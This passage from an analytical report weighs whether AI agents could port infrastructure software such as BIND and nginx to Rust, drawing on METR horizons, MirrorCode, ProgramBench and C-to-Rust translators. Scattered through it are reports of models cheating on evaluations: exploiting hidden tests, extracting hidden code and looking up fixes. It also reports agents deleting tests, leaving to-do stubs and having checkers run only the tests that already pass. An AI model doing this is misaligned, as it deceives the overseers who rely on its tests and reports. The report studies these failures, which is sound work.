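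METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because, it says, measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be very sensitive to broken tasks. If 1 task in 50 has a faulty scoring program, even a perfect agent would score only 98%. METR expects the true 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the others, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. If so, the other horizons could be used to estimate how fast the 99% horizon is growing, but its current length would still be unknown.

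An agent's success rate on tasks does not measure the reliability of the software it delivers. An agent that fails half its tasks could still produce a name server that gives one wrong answer in a billion, as long as someone detects and discards the failed attempts. The agent's own reliability matters most when errors are hard to detect, as with timing leaks in an encryption library.

### Clean tasks and real work

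METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with precise instructions and automatic scoring, but most real work is messier. This is Nathan Witkin's main reason for arguing, in *Against the METR graph*, that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about when AI will replace workers. Witkin builds on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. The tasks involve no other agents to coordinate with, few limit resources, and few punish mistakes heavily.

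For a port, some of these objections matter more than others. Automatic scoring is a serious limitation for predicting how well AI will manage a team, but less so for a port, because differential testing can score much of that work automatically too. Limits on resources matter more, since a kernel that gives the right results at half the speed would not replace Linux. Mistakes also do much more harm in code that faces attackers than in a benchmark, where a failed run costs a few dollars and lowers the score.

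METR largely accepts the general criticism. It says on its page that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, and that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when scored holistically. It also compares its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Someone who knows the field can often do the same task much faster, and Naam cites an estimated gap of up to tenfold. If a BIND maintainer works ten times as fast as METR's engineers, a year of the maintainer's work equals ten years on METR's scale. That adds 3.3 doublings, which would take 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 23 months if it doubles every seven.

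AI companies have begun to publish success rates on their own staff's work, and these are much lower than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and 35% of those of four to eight hours. Seven months earlier, the task length at which one model succeeded half the time had already passed 16 hours on METR's scale. OpenAI's success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, which is probably the closest of these types of work to internet infrastructure.

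The gap is wider at 80% success. Naam estimates horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. He calculates that METR-based projections are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If progress on real work kept pace with the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would delay each date by about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months.

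Naam argues that progress has fallen behind the METR trend, since OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than that trend would predict. OpenAI's results at lower success rates suggest otherwise. In March, agents completed 23% of its two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The task length they could complete at these lower rates therefore more than doubled in seven months, which at least matches METR's long-run trend. Agents seem to be improving faster at sometimes finishing long tasks than at reliably finishing short ones. However, OpenAI estimated both the task lengths and the success rates itself, and a change in what its researchers ask agents to do could distort the comparison.

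Tasks that depend on judgment remain harder still. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR staff found none of them useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Porting existing software requires less of this judgment than designing something new.

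### Cheating

METR's most recent problem is that some models cheat on its tasks. METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any public model it had run on its standard agent setup. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy to raise its score. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

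When a model cheats on some tasks, its measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR finds and scores those runs. METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review them. Runs with undetected cheating still count as successes.

An agent told to port a C library to Rust could also pass every comparison with the original by writing a thin Rust wrapper that calls the old C code. A reviewer would easily catch this by checking what the program links to. Subtler tricks, such as storing the answers to known test queries, are a reason to keep some tests hidden from the agent.

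### One long task or many short ones

The dates for person-year tasks are relevant to rewriting a program only if the rewrite is a single long task. METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems in a row as one-hour tasks, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

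Estimates of when AI could port BIND differ by years depending on whether the port is treated as one task or many. By ISC's line-count formula, writing BIND from scratch would take 138 person-years, or 276,000 hours, and a port should take less. If the full 276,000 hours were one indivisible task, Mythos Preview would have been about 14 doublings short of it in March 2026. The 50% horizon would then reach that length in late 2030 if it doubled every four months, or in mid-2034 if it doubled every seven. If an engineer could instead split the port into pieces of less than 16 hours, each with a good test, task length was already no longer the main obstacle in March 2026.

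Much of the work of porting a server seems to divide into pieces that can be done separately. An agent can translate a function that parses one type of DNS record, and compare its output with the C version's on millions of inputs, without knowing much about the rest of the server. Suppose an engineer divides nginx's 166,000 lines into about 3,300 pieces of 50 lines, and an agent gets 99% of them right. About 33 pieces would be wrong, and the port's success would depend mostly on how many of those the tests caught.

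Other parts are harder to separate. C programs often pass a memory address from function to function without recording which function must release the memory. Rust requires a clear owner, and choosing one can force changes across many files. A kernel's rules for which processor may touch which data at a given moment also affect many parts of the code. These decisions resemble METR's debugging example, and a mistake in one may not show until the pieces run together under load.

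Porting a program therefore probably involves a few long tasks and many short ones. Even the long tasks are much shorter than the whole project, so forecasts that treat a program as a single task probably put the date of a working copy too late. The size of that error depends on how well agents keep a large design coherent while working on its parts. METR's individual tasks test this ability only indirectly. Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark tests it more directly by having models rebuild whole programs.

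## Benchmarks that ask AI to rebuild whole programs

In 2026, two research teams published benchmarks in which an AI agent must rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of one, MirrorCode, and none of the other, ProgramBench. It probably did better on MirrorCode because agents there could see many of the tests and worked for much longer. Program size doesn't explain the gap, since half of ProgramBench's programs are much shorter than one that Opus 4.7 rebuilt almost perfectly in MirrorCode. An agent porting BIND or nginx would also have many visible tests and a long time to work. But the largest successful rebuild that MirrorCode's developers describe is a tenth the length of nginx, and neither benchmark covers much of what makes infrastructure software hard to replace.

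### Why bug-fixing benchmarks no longer settle the question

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, uses real bug reports from open-source projects. The agent gets the code from before the fix and must change it so that a set of tests passes. The top score on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 problems, had reached 97.0% by September 1, 2026, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Vals AI now lists the benchmark as archived.

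That score is hard to trust. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, would therefore be faulty, so a model that fixed every bug properly might still score well below 97%. Some models may be reproducing the published fix from memory, though repairs to the tests could also explain part of the rise.

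SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor with a similar weakness. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's audit for the code-editor company Cursor, found that one model had looked up 63% of its successful fixes on the benchmark instead of working them out. Even a sound score would be little evidence that AI could rewrite a name server, because the agent is repairing a program that someone else designed.

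### MirrorCode

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, has 25 target programs, including Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for cryptography, compression and bioinformatics. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. The agent has no internet access and cannot use third-party libraries.

The agent then writes a replacement in a language that Epoch AI assigns. To solve the task, the new program must print exactly what the original prints on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. The tests come from the original project's test suite, real-world data and cases that a language model helped write. The agent can score its code against the visible tests while it works, but Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests to catch programs that merely store the answers. Epoch AI also scores the code on a separate system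 that lacks the original program, so code that simply calls the original fails too.

The best-documented result is for gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, narrowly missing the benchmark's requirement for success, and failed on a rare case in a command for editing dates.

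At 40 hours a week, 2 to 17 weeks of human work is 80 to 680 hours, or 5 to 42 times the 16-hour time horizon that METR gives as a minimum for Claude Mythos Preview. This near-success suggests that agents can handle much longer jobs when they have a working original to copy and plenty of tests, but one near-success doesn't establish a time horizon, and the human time is an estimate.

Opus 4.7 led at the June launch with a solve rate of 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the team's estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar utility. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model failed the most complex tasks. The 19-day run was on one of the largest programs and cost $2,600. Epoch AI cites it to show how much it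 lets agents spend, not as a successful rebuild.

Scores on the current leaderboard aren't comparable with the 56%. Epoch AI now leaves out the small programs and runs the 15 medium and large ones in two languages each, usually Go and Ada. A stronger model could score below 56% because the easiest programs are gone. Models get three attempts at each of the 30 tasks, with up to seven days and 10 billion tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Epoch AI still describes the benchmark as not fully solved.

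One reader of Epoch AI's newsletter objected that the target programs have little architecture and are mostly collections of standard functions that an agent can write one at a time. That fairly describes a toolkit with 40 separate commands, but it fits an interpreter less well because an interpreter's parts have to work together on every program it runs. A name server has some parts that can be written separately and others that have to work together.

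### ProgramBench

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar challenge with 200 open-source programs, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the interpreter for the PHP language. The median program has 8,635 lines. The agent again gets documentation and a program it can run but not read, and it has no internet access. It can write the replacement in any language.

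The main difference is that the agent sees none of the tests. Another AI agent wrote them, with access to the original source code. It tracked which lines of the code its tests ran and kept adding tests to cover the rest. The researchers then discarded any test that the original program did not always pass, or that a dummy program could pass. That left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

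None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues first tried solved any of the tasks. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. All the models scored higher on simple utilities than on FFmpeg or PHP.

The first success came within days. GPT-5.5 had solved one task by May 11, according to the project's leaderboard, ProgramBench (2026). The program was cmatrix, which fills a terminal with falling characters in the style of *The Matrix*, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks 2*, an interview with Yang. GPT-5.5 also passed at least 95% of the tests on 13.5% of the programs at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 1.5% at its default setting. Because more reasoning raised its score on this looser measure ninefold, the launch scores probably understated what models could already do.

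Later scores should be read with care because Anthropic's safeguards can make its Claude Fable 5 model refuse a request or pass it to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on 100% of ProgramBench, so a score listed for Fable 5 may largely reflect Opus 4.8's work. Similar safeguards might also hinder a real project to rewrite security software.

### Why the scores are so far apart

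| | MirrorCode at launch | ProgramBench at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 25 | 200 |
| Original program | Can run, cannot read | Can run, cannot read |
| Tests the agent can see | About two-thirds | None |
| Language | Assigned | Agent's choice |
| Time limit | None | 6 hours |
| Cost with Opus 4.7 | $251 for gotree | $3.81 per program on average |
| Needed to solve a task | Every test | Every test |
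| Opus 4.7's solve rate | 56% | 0% |

Both benchmarks require a perfect score, so strict scoring alone can't explain the gap. It does mean that one small weakness can fail a whole program. If a program faced 770 independent tests, it would need a 99.91% chance of passing each one to have an even chance of passing them all. In practice, failures cluster, so the requirement is somewhat less severe, but an agent that can't see any tests has little chance of finding its last few mistakes.

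The six-hour limit rarely ended a run, because agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. GPT-5.4 stopped after an average of 16 calls to the model, at a cost of 33 cents. These agents had received no feedback that their programs were wrong, whereas in MirrorCode a failed visible test gives the agent a reason to continue. An agent's decision to stop is therefore very weak evidence that a port of infrastructure software is complete.

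Some of ProgramBench's tests may also be unfair. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented command. But the forum post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* identifies two commands in the bioinformatics tool seqtk that the tests use and the supplied documentation omits, so an agent would have to guess that they existed. If there are many such cases, a perfect score could be nearly impossible on some tasks, though they seem unlikely to account for almost all of the failures. The ProgramBench paper gives no human score, and Epoch AI's times for people are estimates, so neither benchmark shows how far models are from a good engineer under the same conditions.

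MirrorCode's higher score seems the better guide to porting open-source infrastructure, because the agent would also have the original's test suite and could run for weeks. It would have the source code too, which neither benchmark allows. ProgramBench is more useful as a warning about untested cases, because its agents had to decide for themselves what to check and almost always missed something.

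### Memorized source code

All of ProgramBench's programs are open source, and its developers say the models certainly saw them in training. An agent that appears to work out a program's behavior could therefore be partly recalling its code. MirrorCode has the same problem with its public programs.

Yang and colleagues tested for memorization by making models write in a different programming language than the original program used. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did noticeably worse, all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the rest barely changed. The researchers conclude that memorization currently has little effect on the scores. The results don't fully support this conclusion, because the two models that did worse had the best scores in the first round. A model could also remember a program's design and translate it, so changing the language doesn't remove the advantage of having memorized it.

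Epoch AI looked for signs that models had memorized its target programs. Models rebuilt several programs for which it found no such signs and failed to rebuild others for which it did. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that memorization doesn't dominate the results, but can't rule out that memorization had some effect.

Memorization matters less here than in most uses of a benchmark. BIND, nginx and Linux are public too, and an agent porting them would have the source code, so recalling it would help little. The scores are a less reliable guide to closed-source router software, which models are less likely to have seen in training, although the vendor could supply the source.

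Looking up the original source code is cheating in these tests but would be normal in a port. When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access and told them not to cheat, AI judges flagged the three stronger models on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly for finding the original code. The nine judges disagreed with one another on 40% to 57% of those models' tasks. Maintainers would have a similar problem if they relied on AI reviewers to check whether an agent had followed their instructions. Snorkel AI (2026) notes that the ProgramBench team later reported cheating even with the internet blocked.

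### What the tests leave out

Even a perfect score would leave much of a large program unchecked. ProgramBench's tests run a median of 86% of a program's lines, more than most developers' own tests do, but coverage is lower for several big projects, including PHP (62%) and FFmpeg (47%). An agent could in principle pass every FFmpeg test even if more than half of the original code had no counterpart in its version.

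The way these benchmarks choose tests also removes most evidence about concurrency, the handling of several tasks at once. If two threads in a name server update the same cache entry, the result may depend on which one writes first, so a test that exposes this will give different results on different runs. ProgramBench drops any test on which the original program's behavior varies, and MirrorCode needs a single correct output to compare with. Timing faults of this kind are among the hardest to find in a kernel or a busy server.

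The benchmarks also do little to test networking. MirrorCode's targets are command-line programs. ProgramBench's list includes Dropbear, which provides encrypted remote logins, and an implementation of QUIC, a protocol that carries web traffic. But its tests compare things like printed output, exit codes and changes to files. These tests are poorly suited to checking what a server does when packets arrive late or out of order, or when a client disconnects halfway through a request.

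Neither benchmark scores speed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a solution could be orders of magnitude slower than the original and still pass. Models chose Python for 36% of their programs, and for 51% when they had to change language. Python is usually far slower than C for this kind of work and would be too slow for a busy name server.

The tests aren't a systematic search for security holes either. A reader of *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* suggested giving a second model the code of the original program and the rewrite, and having it search for an input on which they differ. The rewrite would pass only if the second model found no such input. This search is closer to what an attacker does and would be a more relevant test for infrastructure.

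Maintenance is the other large gap. Among ProgramBench solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. Missing features must account for some of the difference. The models also put most of their code in one to three files and wrote far fewer functions, which were longer on average. This structure may be harmless in a small tool, but ISC spent years breaking up overlong functions in BIND.

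Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering* lists a separate benchmark that tests whether models can keep extending their own code. It has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints. On the strictest of its three measures, leading models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 passed only 14% to 16% of checkpoints. Infrastructure software needs decades of such changes once it is accepted, so this result is more relevant to whether maintainers would take over an AI's code than to whether an AI could write the first version.

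### From gotree to a name server

The table compares gotree with three of ProgramBench's large programs and with the infrastructure software described earlier. The ProgramBench sizes come from Yang and colleagues and exclude external libraries.

| Program | Approximate lines | Compared with gotree |
|---|---|---|
| gotree | 16,000 | 1 |
| zlib | 44,000 | 3 times |
| SQLite | 75,000 | 5 times |
| nginx | 166,000 | 10 times |
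| PHP interpreter | 278,000 | 17 times |
| FRRouting | 460,000 | 29 times |
| FFmpeg | 486,000 | 30 times |
| BIND | 690,000 | 43 times |
| OpenSSL | 989,000 | 62 times |
| Linux kernel | 32.4 million | 2,000 times |

These ratios are rough because the lines were counted under different rules and a line of Go isn't equal to a line of C. They also overstate the gap if an agent can port BIND or FRRouting in parts, since gotree is already about as long as the largest protocol implementation in *RFCAudit*.

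Progress so far gives only a rough basis for forecasting dates. *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task*, a summary of MirrorCode's April preview, gives the length of its calendar utility as 984 lines. Going from that program to gotree in about a year would be four doublings in length, or one every three months. If that pace continued from June 2026, agents would reach programs as long as nginx in spring 2027 and as long as BIND in autumn 2027. But this estimate rests on only two programs, and the calendar utility was an example of what older models could do, not a measured limit. The dates also refer to a working copy under MirrorCode's conditions, with none of the concurrency or hostile traffic that a real server must handle.

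Scores on these benchmarks may soon rise faster than the underlying skill. Yang and colleagues point out that their method for making tasks can also produce training data, and *ProgramGym* (2026) is already an effort to build training environments for agents that reproduce programs. Such training could help with real rewrites, since the work is similar, but it could also teach agents to match printed output without improving the properties of their programs that the tests don't measure.

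For most infrastructure, the agent would have the original source code, which would spare it much of the guesswork that defeated models in ProgramBench. But porting C to Rust is difficult in a different way, because the new code has to keep the old behavior while obeying Rust's rules about memory. Translation benchmarks such as CRUST-Bench measure this difficulty directly.

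## Experiments in translating C to Rust

In 2026, research systems translated C programs of up to about 50,000 lines into Rust without any "unsafe" code, and the translations passed every test the researchers supplied. One team also ran tests its system had never seen, and the translated code failed about a quarter of them. AI can therefore already port C programs of moderate size, but a port that passes every supplied test may still contain many errors. None of the programs was as long as nginx, and few did the kind of work a busy server does.

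### Why C doesn't fit Rust's rules

A C pointer is only a memory address. It doesn't record how much memory is available there, whether another pointer holds the same address, or which function must free the memory. The original programmer had to know all this but may never have written it down. In Rust, each value has one owner, and the program frees the value when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value, but the compiler allows either any number of readers or a single writer at a time.

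The host-name copy from the earlier buffer-overflow example could look like this in C:

```c
void copy_name(char *dst, const char *src, size_t n) {
    for (size_t i = 0; i < n; i++)
        dst[i] = src[i];
}
```

Nothing stops `n` from being larger than the buffer. A literal translation into Rust keeps the pointers and the fault:

```rust
unsafe fn copy_name(dst: *mut u8, src: *const u8, n: usize) {
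    let mut i = 0;
    while i < n {
        *dst.add(i) = *src.add(i);
        i += 1;
    }
}
```

A safe version uses slices, which combine an address with a length:

```rust
fn copy_name(dst: &mut [u8], src: &[u8]) -> Result<(), NameTooLong> {
    let room = dst.get_mut(..src.len()).ok_or(NameTooLong)?;
    room.copy_from_slice(src);
    Ok(())
}
```

If the name is too long, this version copies nothing and returns an error. It is easy to write, but it takes different arguments and can fail, so every function that calls it has to change too. The C version also lets both pointers point into the same packet. The Rust compiler rejects a call that borrows one buffer for reading and writing at once, so the caller may need to split the buffer or make a copy.

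Data that many functions can change is harder still. *ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a global counter of printed lines that a signal handler also uses. The operating system can run the handler at almost any moment, so an ordinary lock would be unsafe. The model had to choose an integer type that the program can update in a single step.

Macros are another obstacle. They are names that the C compiler replaces with other text before it reads the code, and the replacement text often differs between machines. A translator that expands macros first gets ordinary C, but only for one machine.

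C also leaves the result of some operations undefined. If a sum is too large for a signed integer, the C standard allows any outcome, so the old program's behavior depends on its compiler. By default, Rust stops the program in a debug build and wraps the sum around to a negative number in a release build. The release build of a port can therefore behave differently from both the original program and the port's debug build.

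### Translation by fixed rules

C2Rust, built by Immunant and Galois, translates C to Rust by fixed rules, without a language model. Its output resembles the second version of `copy_name`, so it is about as unsafe as the C. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) found that an average of 69.6% of the lines in C2Rust's output were unsafe. The output is also long. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that C2Rust translated pocketpy, a Python interpreter with 23,271 lines of C, into 97,354 lines of Rust with 7,701 raw-pointer declarations.

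C2Rust, which translates code by fixed rules, can handle large programs with no model costs, but researchers disagree on how often its output works. The main test set is CRUST-Bench, which pairs 100 C projects with Rust interfaces and tests. *Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that C2Rust's output passed all the tests for 98 of the 100 projects. Farrukh and colleagues tried C2Rust on 24 of the same projects, and its output passed all the tests for only 5.

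The two results can't both hold under the same conditions, so the teams must have run the tool or the tests differently. Manual repair is one possible reason for the difference. To run C2Rust on six interpreters, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues had to adjust each program's build and correct errors in the output. Four of the six then passed every test.

### How a newer system works

Newer systems have a language model redesign the code and use ordinary software to check its work. ORBIT, the system that Farrukh and colleagues built, goes through these steps:

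1. **Dependencies.** A parser finds which functions call which. ORBIT then sorts them so that each function comes after the ones it calls, and treats functions that call one another in a circle as one unit.
2. **Skeleton.** An agent creates a Rust project with the data types, function signatures and translated tests, but only a placeholder for the body of each function. It replaces raw pointers in the signatures where it can, and repairs the skeleton until it compiles.
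3. **Matching.** ORBIT records which placeholder corresponds to each C function. A C function that only frees memory may have none, because Rust frees memory automatically.
4. **Translation.** An agent fills in one function at a time. A separate program then checks that the placeholder is gone, because some models had simply replaced it with a to-do comment.
5. **Compiler feedback.** Another agent uses the compiler's error messages to repair the code. ORBIT runs the compiler again itself and doesn't rely on the agent's report.
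6. **Removal of unsafe code.** Once all the functions are in place, an agent rewrites the unsafe parts that remain.
7. **Equivalence tests.** A last agent runs the translated tests and repairs failures, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The checks make a large difference. Farrukh and colleagues also used a single prompt to ask an agent to translate LTRE, a 1,212-line pattern-matching program. The result compiled and passed its tests, but the agent had fully translated only 64.4% of the functions and written only 12 tests to replace about 450 in C.

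ENCRUST starts from the unsafe Rust that C2Rust generates and replaces one function at a time. Each new function initially has a wrapper that accepts the old pointers, so its callers don't have to change yet. If the whole program then fails to compile or fails a test, ENCRUST restores the unsafe version. This keeps the program working at every step, but some of it may stay unsafe.

Reboot, the system that Wang, Paulsen and colleagues built, divides a program by feature. Its agents remove features from the C program until little is left, translate that small program, and then restore the features one by one in Rust. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, the smallest version could only print fixed strings. Every stage is a complete program, so the agents can test it as a whole and reorganize the code.

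### Results on the supplied tests

Reboot translated six interpreters of 6,332 to 23,271 lines into Rust with no unsafe blocks, and all six passed every supplied test. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost $463 to $1,782. The agents needed help from a person 1 to 11 times per program, for about five minutes each time. Only 3 of the 29 requests involved a design decision. In most of the others, the person clarified the task or corrected an agent, such as one that had deleted 21 tests. One of the researchers gave all the help, so an outsider might need more time.

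ORBIT passed all the tests on 22 of its 24 CRUST-Bench programs without human help. It got the same score with expert-written interfaces as with ones it had generated, but failed on a different pair of programs each time, so some of the failures were probably due to chance and another attempt could fix them. TRAIL, the system in *Translator vs. Challenger*, passed on 69 of the full 100 CRUST-Bench projects with its best model. The gap is weak evidence about which method is better, because the two teams used different models and selections of projects, and TRAIL allowed only three rounds of repair after the tests.

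The largest program that any of these systems translated without unsafe code was cflow, a tool that charts the calls between C functions. *SpeC2Rust* (Yao, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives its length as 49,757 lines. The paper's system writes a specification for each part of a program, then generates Rust from it. The port cost $36.50 and took about three hours. It passed every test, but there were only 15 test cases for 487 functions. The Rust version is less than a quarter as long as the C. Unused library code may explain much of the difference, but 15 tests can't show whether the port kept every feature.

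ENCRUST translated a longer program, the 106,123-line image compressor optipng. All 15 of ENCRUST's ports passed their tests, but together they still had about 86,000 unsafe lines, only 37.8% fewer than C2Rust's output. ENCRUST used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a current model might remove many more unsafe lines.

| System | Programs | Longest, in lines of C | Code without "unsafe" | Programs that passed all supplied tests | Human help |
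|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reboot | 6 | 23,271 | 100% | 6 | 1 to 11 short interventions each |
| ORBIT | 24 | 3,621 | 99.9% of lines | 22 | None |
| SpeC2Rust | 8 | 49,757 | 100% | 8 | None reported |
| ENCRUST | 15 | 106,123 | About 86,000 unsafe lines left | 15 | None reported |
| TRAIL | 100 | Not stated | 96.6% of functions | 69 | None reported |

The sizes in the table are only roughly comparable. The Unix program tail has 1,758 lines in the Reboot study and 14,423 in the ENCRUST study, probably because the larger figure includes shared library code or counts translated code.

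### Results on unseen tests

Reboot's 62% is the pass rate for pocketpy on tests that the system had never seen, not the share of code it translated. For each interpreter, one of the researchers spent 10 to 20 hours preparing this second set of tests, using the original C program's output as the correct answers. Together, the six ports passed 820 of the 1,096 tests, or 75%.

| Interpreter | Lines of C | Supplied tests | Unseen tests passed |
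|---|---|---|---|
| wren | 8,325 | 851 | 92% |
| awk | 6,332 | 279 | 79% |
| gnu-bc | 7,525 | 134 | 79% |
| mujs | 17,090 | 187 | 75% |
| picoc | 8,486 | 154 | 70% |
| pocketpy | 23,271 | 83 | 62% |

Wang, Paulsen and colleagues also ran JavaScript's official conformance tests on mujs. The original program passes 9,853 of them, and the port passed 84% of those. A second port, made without dividing the work by feature, passed only 36% of the conformance tests. Both ports passed all 187 supplied tests, so a maintainer with only those tests could not have told which port was better.

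Yao and colleagues found that a rival system, SmartC2Rust, left out part of the Unix program pwd when translating it, yet its version passed the tests. The program prints the current directory. If the usual system call fails, perhaps because the path is too long, the C version works out the answer by climbing the directory tree one level at a time. SmartC2Rust's version uses only the usual call. It passed because neither of the two test cases exposed the missing method.

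The systems could score higher than this. Reboot used the second set of tests only to measure the finished ports. In a real project, an engineer could give the failures back to the agents, generate more tests from the original program, and repeat. This process, called differential testing, should raise the pass rate well above 75%.

### DARPA's TRACTOR program

DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a program called TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) to automate the translation of large C codebases into memory-safe Rust. TRACTOR has published 150 C test programs and a first evaluation of six teams. According to Farrukh and colleagues, the teams translated an average of 82.2% of the programs correctly, with scores from 48.0% to 98.7%. Intel's IDEAS tool is one entry in TRACTOR, but these figures don't identify its score.

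Even 98.7% is weak evidence that the tools could rewrite a server. Names such as "033_bitfield" and "030_int_underflow" suggest that many of the programs each test a single feature of C. The first evaluation seems to test the basic skills that a large translation needs, but not whether the tools can combine them in a large codebase.

TRACTOR keeps its official tests hidden from the systems, so its results are more informative than a pass on tests the systems were given. Farrukh and colleagues tried ORBIT on 13 of the 15 programs that the six TRACTOR teams had found hardest. ORBIT passed 9 of them, or 69%, while the teams had averaged 49% on the same 13. But the comparison favors ORBIT, because the researchers chose programs on which the teams had done badly.

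Some of ORBIT's failures came from small differences between C functions and their nearest Rust equivalents. C's usual function for writing a string stops at the first zero byte, but ORBIT used a Rust function that writes every byte. In another program, it replaced a C calculation with a less precise one, which changed the results for some inputs. As with Cloudflare's change to the order of DNS records, the new code looks reasonable but can break other programs that depend on the old behavior.

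### Whether longer programs are harder

Reboot's results suggest that the number of supplied tests matters at least as much as program length. The longest interpreter, pocketpy, had the lowest score on unseen tests but also the fewest supplied tests. Wren and picoc are almost the same length, but Wren had more than five times as many supplied tests, and its port scored 22 percentage points higher. Six programs are too few to separate the two effects, and a single test file may contain several tests.

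A program's structure also affects how hard it is to translate. ORBIT had more trouble with LTRE than with libm17, a library more than twice as long. Much of libm17 consists of calculations that an agent can check separately. LTRE passes its data through closely connected stages, so a mistake in one stage causes failures in later ones. In a name server, probably the code that reads each type of record is more like libm17 and the code that follows aliases and updates the cache is more like LTRE.

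A program's length seems to matter most when a system doesn't divide the work well. Without its feature-by-feature method, Reboot failed twice on pocketpy. On the first attempt, the translating agent called the original C program instead of replacing it. On the second, the supervising agent told the checking agents to run only the tests that already passed. Adding AI supervisors therefore doesn't guarantee that one of them will report a failure, which is a serious problem for plans to rewrite large programs with little human review.

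The cost of running the models doesn't appear to be a major obstacle. Reboot cost 6 to 11 cents per line of C. If cost and time grew in proportion to length, porting nginx would cost about $9,000 to $19,000 and take three to six weeks. Porting 100 million lines would cost roughly $6 million to $11 million. Larger programs may well cost more per line, but even ten times as much would be small compared with the cost of human programmers.

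### Security, speed and server software

Reboot's ports removed the memory-corruption flaws that Rust is mainly used to prevent. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues put 20 old security flaws back into mujs, translated it, and ran the known attacks on the translation. Fourteen of the flaws were gone. Four more could no longer corrupt memory but could still cause another kind of failure, such as running out of memory. The last two still let an attacker crash the program by exhausting its stack, which Rust doesn't prevent.

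The ports were also slower. For five of the six interpreters, the median test took 28% to 51% longer than in C, although the researchers had not tried to speed up the Rust code. The Rust version of mujs can't free groups of objects that refer to one another. That may be harmless in a script that runs for a few seconds, but a name server with the same fault could run out of memory over several months.

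Like MirrorCode and ProgramBench, these experiments provide little evidence about concurrency. Farrukh and colleagues excluded multithreaded programs, and Sim and colleagues discarded any generated test input that gave different results on two runs. The experiments also include little operating-system code. Sim and colleagues mention an earlier system, LLMigrate, which its developers tested on three Linux kernel modules.

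A more realistic approach is to replace one module of a large system and leave the rest in place. *Req2Rust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with five C++ modules from the operating system OpenHarmony. Its Rust ports passed 87.9% of the available tests, compared with 45.4% for those by Claude Code, a general coding agent, running the same model. Some unsafe code must remain where new Rust modules exchange data with old C++ ones, so a gradual rewrite would gain its full safety benefit only near the end.

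## Reports from large AI-led rewrites

In 2026, Anthropic and GitHub described three large rewrites, now serving real users, in which AI agents wrote much of the code. The best documented is Bun, a JavaScript runtime more than three times as long as nginx, which moved from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Checking the code took at least six times as long as writing it for Bun, and roughly 20 times as long for Anthropic's Messages API. AI can therefore already port programs the size of much of the internet's infrastructure software, if the owner has very good tests or live traffic to compare. But none of the three programs was a name server, an encryption library or a kernel, and both companies sell AI coding tools.

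### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside the browser and includes a web server, a package manager and a test runner. Its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that it had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Zig is much newer than C but also leaves memory management to the programmer. Sumner lists a sample of the bugs his team fixed in the last Zig version, and many are of kinds that Rust is meant to prevent, such as using memory after freeing it. Bun is therefore the closest of the three cases to a port of C infrastructure.

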